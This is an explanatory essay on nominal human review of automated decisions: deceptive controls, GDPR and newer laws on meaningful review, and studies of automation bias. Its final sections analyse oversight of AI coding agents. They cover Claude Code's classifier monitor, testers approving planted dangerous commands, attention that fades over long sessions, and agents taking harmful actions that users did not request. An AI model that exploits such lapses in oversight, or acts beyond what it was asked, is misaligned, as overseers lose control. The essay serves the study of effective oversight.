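Sunstein observes that the law rarely regulates manipulation. Manipulation takes so many forms that a general rule against it is hard to write, especially in societies that value free markets and free speech. American law concentrates on deception, which is easier to define.

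The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. Hsu and colleagues mention that the FTC considers whether a design has caused "substantial injury", but that belongs to a separate test for unfair practices, which also requires that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid the injury and that it is greater than any benefit to consumers or competition.

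A popularity slider that shuffles posts could meet the test for deception if popularity matters to users, and so could a fake button in an app that consumers buy. The button in the sales office is a harder case, because the company is fooling its own employees. The FTC would have a clearer case against a software vendor that had fooled the company too. The truthful two-point right would be safe unless the advertising implied that people could use it to correct the program's large mistakes. New York's crosswalk buttons are almost certainly outside the FTC's reach, because a city runs them.

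The European Union's Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Users don't have to show that they lost money. Platforms must also explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options users have for changing them. A social network could hardly explain its shuffling slider truthfully without revealing the trick.

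The rule covers services such as social networks and online marketplaces, so it would apply to the slider but not to either of the forecasting programs. It also doesn't apply to practices that EU consumer or data-protection law already covers. A placebo setting that misleads consumers may be an unfair commercial practice under consumer law, and the authorities would then have to use that law instead.

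Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the use of subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques in AI systems, but only if three conditions are met. The technique must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

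The harm threshold excludes most placebo controls. A shuffled feed of sports posts wouldn't meet it, but a fake filter that let dieting videos keep reaching someone with an eating disorder might. The "Correct this forecast" button could count as a deceptive technique if the program uses AI, but the ban would apply only if the button was likely to cause serious harm, such as ruinous financial losses. A truthful offer of a two-point right is even less likely to fall under the ban. Even if it persuaded a hospital to accept a dangerous medical model, regulators would have to show that the offer was a manipulative technique despite being truthful.

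### How to offer a small right honestly

None of these laws clearly covers a truthfully described right to change a forecast by up to two points, so much depends on how companies present it. They need to state the limit, but that may not be enough, because "two points" means little by itself. They could display, "This forecast is typically off by about 17 points. You can change it by up to two." They could also explain the limit, for example by saying that larger changes usually make the forecasts worse.

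Once the true results are in, the program can show each person their average error with and without their adjustments. Over 20 forecasts, any gain from such small changes could easily be luck, so the program should keep a running total over several hundred. The company would also learn which employees have information the model lacks. It could then give real control to the people who need it by widening those employees' limits and letting anyone with important news request a larger change and explain why.

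Sunstein and Gaffe suggest reducing algorithm aversion more directly, by telling people how much better the algorithm performs and what they lose by not using it. This should also satisfy Klenk if the company chooses the method because it gives people a reason to use the program. It may persuade fewer people than a right to adjust, since proof of accuracy doesn't always overcome the aversion. A company can combine the two by presenting the accuracy figures first and offering the right to adjust as a convenience.

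Dead controls should be repaired, accurately labeled or removed. The slider can become a "Shuffle" button, and an elevator button that works only for firefighters with a key can be labeled that way. Cost is a weaker excuse for a software company than for a city with old crosswalk buttons, because one update can remove a fake button from every user's screen.

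## When is human review of an automated decision real?

A human reviewer who changes nothing can mislead people, as a fake button does, and can also free a company from legal duties. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, such as refusing them a loan. The restriction applies if a bank's software rejects an applicant by itself, but not if an employee weighs the software's recommendation together with other information before rejecting her. A bank can therefore avoid the restriction by adding a reviewer, and it saves the most money if that reviewer does very little.

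The law also uses human review as a remedy. A company may fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract or if the person has explicitly agreed. It must then let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the result. Review can be a formality at either stage, whether a reviewer looks at a case before the decision, to take it outside Article 22, or after a complaint, as a safeguard for a decision that software has already made.

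Europe's data-protection regulators wrote in joint guidelines, first drafted in 2017, that a company can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies the software's output without any actual influence on the result, the decision still counts as solely automated. The oversight has to be meaningful "rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum time per case and no test for telling a careful reviewer from a careless one, so courts have had to work out what counts as meaningful.

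### The Uber drivers

Uber told several drivers that it had deactivated their accounts for fraud. They lost significant income and had no personal contact with the company, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The drivers asked how Uber had reached its decisions. The GDPR requires a company to explain the logic of a decision covered by Article 22, so their right to an explanation depended largely on whether the decisions were solely automated. Uber said a specialist team had checked the software's fraud signals, and a lower court accepted this in 2021.

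In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases against Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. It found that Uber's human reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", according to Fountain Court Chambers, a group of London barristers. Nobody had spoken to the drivers before Uber deactivated their accounts, and Uber had not shown what qualifications or knowledge its reviewers had. A conversation can bring out facts that the software doesn't have. For example, a driver whose cancelled trips look like fraud might have had a faulty phone.

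According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, the court found that Uber had wrongly refused to give information to three of the four drivers, but that the fourth had not sufficiently shown this. The court also noted that Uber had not argued that protecting its trade secrets made a complete refusal necessary and proportionate. In October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023).

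The judges relied on what Uber could prove and never watched the reviewers at work. A company with careful reviewers might therefore lose because it kept poor records, and one with careless reviewers might win by documenting a thorough process that nobody follows.

### The SCHUFA credit score

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, dealt with a decision split between two companies. A lender had refused a man credit because of a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. He asked SCHUFA to explain how it calculated the score and to erase some of his data. According to National Law Review, SCHUFA maintained that it only produced a number and that any harm came from the lender's independent decision.

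The court disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign, keep or end a contract. A score that was too low led to a refusal "in almost all cases", and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that this was enough even if people at the bank took part in the decision. The court also wanted to close a gap that would arise if only the bank's step counted as the decision. The bank would then have to give the applicant an explanation that it couldn't provide, while SCHUFA, which could provide one, would not have to.

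The judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. The ruling doesn't outlaw credit scores, though. The CJEU sent the case back to a court in Wiesbaden to decide whether an exception in German law allowed this kind of scoring.

The Amsterdam court looked at what the reviewers had done, while the court in the SCHUFA case looked at how closely the outcomes followed the score. The second kind of evidence is easier to collect but can mislead, because a bank employee who reads every file carefully might still agree with a very accurate score almost every time. That wouldn't have helped SCHUFA, since the court asked what determined the outcome, not how careful the bank's staff were. The judgment also doesn't make clear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the ruling to apply,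 so a bank that followed the score in 70 percent of cases couldn't be sure whether it was affected.

### Newer legal definitions

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22, which came close to banning significant decisions that were solely automated. Under section 80 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, *Automated decision-making*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The change took effect on 5 February 2026, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect* (2026). British companies may now automate many more significant decisions, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, challenge the result and obtain human intervention. These duties apply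 only to solely automated decisions, so companies still have a reason to add a reviewer.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data-protection regulator, proposed criteria for "meaningful" human review in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the relevant data, and have the discretion to change the decision before the company applies it to anyone. People who only designed the system or entered the data don't count as reviewers. The reviewer has to meet the criteria for every decision, because occasional spot checks leave some decisions unreviewed.

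The ICO is lenient in one of its examples of meaningful human involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human-resources manager reviews the data and issues a warning. It is unclear from the example whether the manager asked the employee for an explanation. If the clock was wrong, a manager who only rereads its data will confirm the mistake.

California's privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, according to the test quoted in Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to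 make or change the decision on that basis. An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions. The California Privacy Protection Agency dropped this to make compliance simpler and to match other jurisdictions, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest* (2025). As the employment law firm Littler points out, an employer can now take a hiring tool out of these rules entirely by involving a person who passes the test.

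A second Californian law, SB 947 or the "No Robo Bosses Act", covers only firing and discipline. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system for these decisions, and if they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the result. If that person can't, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) notes that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". The law also lets the reviewer corroborate the output with the same data that produced it, so it has the same weakness as the ICO's example of the late employee.

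The EU's AI Act, by contrast, makes human oversight of high-risk systems compulsory, and adding a human reviewer doesn't exempt a company from the rules. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them.

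| Law | What the reviewer must be able to do | What a real reviewer changes for the company | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Consider all relevant data and change the decision (regulators' guidelines) | The restriction no longer applies | May 2018 |
| UK GDPR, Article 22A | Understand the system, weigh the relevant data and alter each decision in time (ICO's draft) | The special safeguards no longer apply | 5 February 2026 |
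| California privacy regulations | Interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information and change the decision | The rules on automated decisions no longer apply | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Corroborate the output or reject it | The employer may act on the output | 1 July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | Nothing, because oversight is compulsory | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |

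Companies often misjudge whether their human review is real. The ICO spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and concluded that many were probably making solely automated hiring decisions, according to Chambers and Partners' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that many of the employers had described their tools as "decision-support". If a recruiter interviews the 20 applicants that software ranked highest and never opens the other 400 applications, she has made a real decision about the 20, but the software alone rejected the other 400.

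### What a reviewer needs

The laws largely agree that a reviewer needs authority and understanding, but a reviewer can have both and still fail. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) sets out the four conditions for an effective overseer mentioned earlier, from causal power to fitting intentions. In an ordinary office, these conditions mean that a reviewer needs information, competence, time, authority and freedom from penalty for disagreeing.

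The reviewer needs the data that the software used and preferably some information that it didn't use, such as the applicant's own account. The reviewer must also understand both the subject and the system. A doctor who knows medicine but doesn't know that a program often misreads scans from one type of machine will trust its readings of those scans too much.

An organisation can easily promise reviewers enough time, but providing it takes many hours of work. At five minutes each, 10,000 cases take one person about 21 working weeks. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between diagnoses and treatments. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, which is too little time for anyone to read a medical file, whatever their authority.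 Cigna disputed the report and said the program helped it pay doctors faster.

Employers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an algorithm without forbidding it. The health news site STAT reported in 2023 that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, another American insurer, told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1 percent of the length an algorithm had predicted, and that staff who missed the target risked discipline. The company denied basing coverage decisions on the algorithm. The ICO advised in 2019 that reviewers should be confident they won't suffer for overriding a system (Data Protection Report, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making*).

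Smaller burdens can have a similar effect. If a reviewer has to write a paragraph to disagree but only has to click to agree, she will agree more often, especially late in the day. Asking for a short reason either way would remove that difference, but it would make every review slower. A reviewer who lacks the time or freedom to disagree may still take the blame when a decision is wrong.

### Do reviewers catch errors and bias?

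Reviewers often miss an automated system's mistakes even when they have the training, authority and information to correct them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI, some of which were deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 46 percent when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the share fell from 80 to 20 percent.

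The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether human reviewers correct an AI's bias (Gaudeul et al., *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024). About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some used an ordinary system that discriminated, and others used one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

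The professionals' decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still influenced what they decided. A reviewer can therefore add bias as well as remove it. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers saw a need for guidance on when to override a recommendation.

Even excellent reviewers may also miss discrimination, because it is hard to see in one file at a time. Suppose software rejects 30 percent of women and 20 percent of equally qualified men. Each rejected woman may look like a borderline candidate, and the difference shows only when someone compares hundreds of decisions. A company that wants to find this kind of bias should examine statistics on its decisions.

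A child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers a more encouraging example. Call workers there see a risk score when they decide whether to investigate a report of neglect or abuse. For a time, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the workers were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

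The difference may come from what the reviewers knew. The call workers had heard the caller's story and could look up the family's records, so they could notice when a score made no sense. The radiologists had only the image. This comparison is loose, because the studies differ in many other ways and the hotline data come from an accident rather than random assignment. But it fits the Amsterdam court's concern that nobody had talked to the drivers.

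It also matters whether reviewers see the software's answer before forming their own view. Agudo and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, had people judge whether defendants were guilty with the help of a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Its mistakes harmed their judgments more when they saw its answer first. An organisation could ask reviewers to record a provisional decision before seeing the software's answer, at least where an error would do serious harm, but they would then have to do the work that the software was supposed to save them.

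Ben Green, an American policy scholar, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He concluded that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. He argues that an agency should have to present evidence that its proposed oversight works before using an algorithm. The hotline study suggests that some agencies could do so.

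### How review can add errors

A reviewer who catches some mistakes can still make the results worse. Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 200 of them wrong. If a reviewer overturns 10 percent of the 200 wrong decisions and 1 percent of the 9,800 right ones, the review corrects 20 errors but adds 98, raising the total from 200 to 278.

| | Weak reviewer | Better reviewer |
|---|---|---|
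| Share of wrong decisions overturned | 10% | 60% |
| Share of right decisions overturned | 1% | 1% |
| Errors corrected | 20 | 120 |
| Right decisions spoiled | 98 | 98 |
| Net change in correct decisions | −78 | +22 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 278 | 178 |

The weak reviewer creates more errors than she corrects, although she is ten times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a right one. There are 49 right decisions for every wrong one, so overturning even a small share of the right ones creates many new errors. If she overturns 1 percent of the right decisions, she has to overturn more than 49 percent of the wrong ones to reduce the total number of errors.

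The same reviewer would help if the software were worse. If 20 percent of the decisions were wrong, she would correct 200 and spoil 80, for a gain of 120. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) and found a similar pattern. Pairing people with an AI tended to improve results where people alone did better than the AI, and to worsen them where the AI alone did better. As software improves, a review process that used to help may start to make decisions worse, even if nobody changes the process.

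The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, which they often aren't. If the software wrongly stops someone's disability benefit, they may lose their home, while a mistaken payment costs the state some money. The weak reviewer's work would be worthwhile if correcting a wrong decision did more than 4.9 times as much good as spoiling a correct one did harm. Review can also give people a hearing, which they may value even when it doesn't improve accuracy. But an organisation that defends its reviewers on such grounds shouldn't also claim that they reduce mistakes.

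Choosing the right cases can help more than adding reviewers. Suppose half of the 200 errors are among the 1,000 cases in which the software was least certain. If the better reviewer checks only those, she corrects 60 errors and spoils nine right decisions, for a gain of 51. That is more than twice the gain from checking everything, with a tenth of the work, and she would have more time for each case. Under the ICO's draft, the other 9,000 decisions would have no meaningful human involvement, so the company would have to provide the safeguards for them. That seems fair, because people whose cases nobody reads would at least have the right to ask for a human.

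### Measuring whether reviewers notice mistakes

Many organisations report how often reviewers override the software, but this figure includes both the errors reviewers fix and the errors they introduce. In the example, the better reviewer overturns 218 decisions, or about 2.2 percent. A reviewer who overturned 218 decisions at random would have the same override rate, but would correct about four errors and reverse about 214 correct decisions.

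A low rate of overrides is also ambiguous, because it can mean that reviewers approve everything or that the computer is rarely wrong. Poland used to sort unemployed people into categories by computer, and clerks changed the result in 0.58 percent of cases, according to a 2019 article by Jędrzej Niklas for the research group AlgorithmWatch. He reports that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and believed the computer was objective. These reasons are stronger evidence of a rubber stamp than the low percentage is.

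An override rate is more informative if you know the software's error rate from another source. If 2 percent of decisions are wrong and reviewers overturn only 0.5 percent, they can't have corrected more than a quarter of the errors. The ICO's 2019 advice sensibly asks companies to flag reviewers who both routinely agree with the system and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output. Frequent agreement is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't prove that the review is token.

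Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker propose a better framework in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), based on signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study tasks such as spotting faint radar blips. The theory separates *sensitivity*, how well people can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from *response bias*, how readily they object. A manager who tells reviewers to override more often may change only their response bias, in which case the reviewers will catch more errors but also overturn more correct decisions. Better information or training can improve sensitivity.

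To measure sensitivity, an organisation needs cases with known answers. It can, for example, add files in which it has deliberately made the software's recommendation wrong, and count how many the reviewers catch. Similarly, airport software inserts images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener reports them.

If reviewers catch 60 of 100 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 50 and 70 percent. That is precise enough to distinguish them from weak reviewers, who would catch about ten. The organisation also needs files with recommendations it has confirmed are correct, to measure how often reviewers wrongly overturn them. It needs many more of these, because a reviewer who overturns 1 percent of correct recommendations will do so only about once in every 100 such files.

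Tests with planted errors can overestimate how many real errors reviewers catch. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, reviewers will catch them more easily. Planting also makes errors more common, and people find common things more easily than rare ones. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. An organisation that plants many errors in one week will probably overestimate how well its reviewers do in other weeks. Planting a few all year would give a more realistic figure and might also keep the reviewers alert.

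Some decisions can't be checked against a known right answer. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan, so it can't test reviewers with refusals it knows to be wrong in that sense. It can still plant clear mistakes, such as an income with a missing zero or a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. To test reviewers' judgement, it can give a sample of real cases to experienced staff who don't see the software's recommendation, then compare their decisions with those of the usual reviewers.

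The tests must not hurt applicants or trap employees. An organisation can use invented people or old cases, but it has to remove them before letters go out. It can tell reviewers about the tests without saying which files are planted, and use the results to improve training and workloads. If it punishes every missed error, reviewers will protect themselves by objecting more often and will spoil more decisions. None of the laws above requires planted errors, but a company in Uber's position could use the results to show a court what its reviewers notice, which it can't do with a description of the team or a log of its clicks.

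## Does nominal control weaken oversight of capable AI systems?

Nominal oversight by a reviewer who catches almost nothing makes an AI system more dangerous only if her presence changes what she or other people do. That could happen in four ways. An organisation might count her as a safeguard and leave out a better one. She might take the blame for failures she couldn't prevent, which spares the people who could fix the system. Approving one request after another might make her less attentive. Her presence might also reassure regulators and the public, so that they demand less.

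No experiment seems to have shown that giving people a placebo or token control weakens oversight. Researchers have tested parts of the claim, and the evidence for reduced attention is much stronger than that for the other three parts.

### When a reviewer replaces a better safeguard

Green found that people mostly can't do what 41 oversight policies require of them, and argues that such policies do damage by creating a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and letting agencies and software vendors escape responsibility for the results. For example, an agency that should have tested its fraud-detection software could instead promise that an official will look at every case.

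Green infers this from the policies and from research on how badly people oversee algorithms. He didn't compare agencies that had to provide oversight with similar agencies that didn't, so his survey can't show which other safeguards the requirement displaced. Without it, some agencies might have used the same software with no checks. He would make "institutional oversight" the main safeguard instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, and the public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use it.

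An experiment with a coding agent suggests how much harm a poor choice of safeguard can do. An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions itself, such as running commands on a computer, instead of only answering questions. Claude Code, an agent made by the American company Anthropic, used to ask by default for the user's permission before running a command or changing a file. In its newer "auto mode", a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look dangerous.

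Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic also checked whether auto mode would block the same commands. The company reports the totals and the disagreements, and the other figures in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

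| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the classifier stopped 89 percent. Adding the testers to the classifier would have increased the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943, so the testers would have been nearly useless but harmless. A company that used only the testers, because it thought human approval was enough, would have stopped only 143 commands, and the harm would have come from leaving out the classifier.

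It is hard to say whether relying on users' approval kept Anthropic from adding a better check to Claude Code. Approval was the default until August 2026, but Anthropic then used its data on how poorly approval worked to justify changing the default. Many users had already turned off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users had at some point used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command. Users who find review tiresome can therefore stop reviewing, which is a different danger from the one Green describes.

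### Blame without power

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analyses several well-known accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. In a "moral crumple zone", the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver. This can happen accidentally or deliberately, according to a description of Elish's work from EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnographic research.

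Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel seemed to show that it had closed. The light showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close. It misled the operators as a sign above a dead crosswalk button misleads pedestrians, but the stakes were much higher.

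Memex's *This morning's Observer column* applies the term to the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Federal investigators found that the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone, but also criticised Uber's safety culture. The car's software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but had not recognised her as a pedestrian. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

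Vasquez could have braked, and the Air France pilots could have saved their plane after the autopilot disconnected. They had formal power, but they had to use it suddenly after long periods in which the machine required no input. Famous accidents also can't show how often people blame the wrong person.

An experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives some support to the idea that blame shifts toward people. Participants judged crashes of cars that a person and a machine controlled together, and they blamed the machine less than the human driver when both had made a mistake. But the drivers in these stories could have prevented the crash. The study also didn't test whether a company that expects its operators to take the blame spends less on fixing its system, which matters most for oversight.

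Holding people responsible can also improve oversight. In a 2000 laboratory study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people made fewer errors with an automated aid when they had to answer for their overall performance or accuracy. Blame is more likely to do damage if the person had no real chance to act. If a developer approves a harmful command after hundreds of harmless ones, her employer may find it easier to point to the record of her approval than to ask why the agent proposed the command.

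### What a 97 percent approval rate means

Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93 percent. The company suspects that many users click without reading, but accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

A 97 percent approval rate could come from either careful or careless review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, two of them dangerous. A careful user rejects both, plus 28 harmless ones because she would rather do the work another way. A careless user rejects 30 at random, with only about a 6 percent chance of rejecting at least one of the dangerous requests.

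The most direct way to tell these users apart is to plant dangerous requests, as the vendor did. A company could also check whether users reject risky commands more often than trivial ones and spend longer on them. If people approve deleting a database as quickly and as often as listing some files, they aren't reading the requests.

The testers' results suggest that people read the requests a little. They rejected 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, whereas ordinary users reject 3 percent of all requests. But most testers missed a command that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous, so the high approval rate can't be due only to most requests being harmless.

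Testers' attention also seemed to fade. They blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is the best evidence for the third mechanism, but Anthropic doesn't report whether the vendor chose the moment of the switch at random. If it didn't, part of the drop may have occurred because the testers who had already seen 50 requests were the ones who click fastest.

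The testers worked in a test environment, and developers might be more careful when their own files are at stake. Anthropic also has an interest in the result because it sells the agent, and it reports that business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 percent more proposed code changes.

Its data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users had also chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

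Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they don't approve everything out of habit. They may give more thought to a few decisions about what the agent should do than to hundreds about single commands. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, so the rejection rate doesn't prove that they would catch a dangerous plan.

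Interruptions are another sign of attention, because a user has to notice something and act on it. A February 2026 Anthropic study, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users interrupted Claude Code in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. Experienced users also let the agent run without approval more often. About 20 percent of new users' sessions had full automatic approval, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

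These users may have moved from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The Decoder is more skeptical, pointing out that they don't intervene much more often. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt even if they were no more vigilant. People interrupt for many reasons, such as changing their minds, so an interruption rate has the same weakness as an approval rate unless someone records what each interruption prevented.

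No outside team seems to have published a comparable approval rate for coding agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines usage data from Claude Code with developers' activity on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. It focuses on how long agents work between human inputs, which isn't evidence of whether someone read the last request before approving it.

Older, independent studies of other kinds of prompt are consistent with Anthropic's evidence. In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues found that only 17 percent of participants paid attention to the permissions an Android app requested during installation. A 2006 review led by Heleen van der Sijs reported that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Many of those alerts didn't matter for the patient, so this range is ambiguous too. But Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that doctors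 became about 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a patient's visit, and unimportant alerts alone are less likely to explain that drop.

### Who finds a human reviewer reassuring?

Nominal control affects regulators partly because of how the law is written. Under several of the data-protection laws described earlier, a company has fewer duties once a person takes a meaningful part in a decision. A nominal reviewer doesn't meet that condition, but a regulator who never inspects the review may not find out.

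The public may be harder to reassure. In Yurrita and colleagues' loan experiment, adding human oversight had no detectable effect on how fair people thought the procedure was. People have been more willing to use a forecasting model when they could slightly adjust its forecasts themselves, but they may be much less reassured to hear that an unknown official can do so.

Diplomats and campaigners have argued about the same problem in weapons for more than a decade. The British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. It argued that a person who presses a fire button in response to a computer's prompts, without understanding the situation, doesn't really control the weapon. A government could still truthfully say that a human had approved every attack.

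American policy uses a different standard. Since 2012, a Pentagon directive has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each shot. Defenders of this looser wording can argue that a commander who decides beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may fire exercises more judgement than an operator with a few seconds to say no. Critics worry that "appropriate" can mean almost anything.

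Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The system has to respond to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, and at least one of those people has to understand both what it can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither condition depends on anyone pressing a button, and an operator who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't meet either one just by doing so.

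During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. An advisory panel to the Pentagon concluded two years later that the system had worked largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. In 2024, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that officers in Gaza spent about 20 seconds on each person marked as a target by a program called Lavender, mainly to check that he was male. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that its analysts examined targets independently.

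These cases support the concern about attention more than the concern about reassurance. Nobody has shown that governments would have accepted stricter limits on weapons if it had been impossible to claim that a human was in charge. But once someone mentions that a human made the decision, the discussion can end before anyone asks what that person knew or how long they had to decide.

### When agents act faster than people can read

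Coding agents have made having too little time to review an everyday problem. Anthropic reports that developers can face dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, each requiring a security decision, often in the middle of other work. Reading 300 requests for 30 seconds each would take two and a half hours, which would make the agent less useful.

Longer tasks also leave more chances for a mistake to get through. If a check stops 89 percent of dangerous commands, and each result is independent, the chance that it stops all ten in a series of ten is about 31 percent. At the testers' rate of 13.6 percent, the chance is practically zero. A reviewer who sees one command at a time may also miss the commands' combined effect.

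People can become worse at catching an AI agent's mistakes as the agent becomes more reliable. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulation while doing other tasks. Participants noticed about 82 percent of the automation's failures when its reliability kept changing, but only about 33 percent when its reliability was constant. Users of a coding agent that almost never does anything dangerous have the same reason to stop checking its actions.

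One response is to have software do the routine checking and leave unusual cases to a person. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user makes fewer decisions this way and has a reason to take each one seriously.

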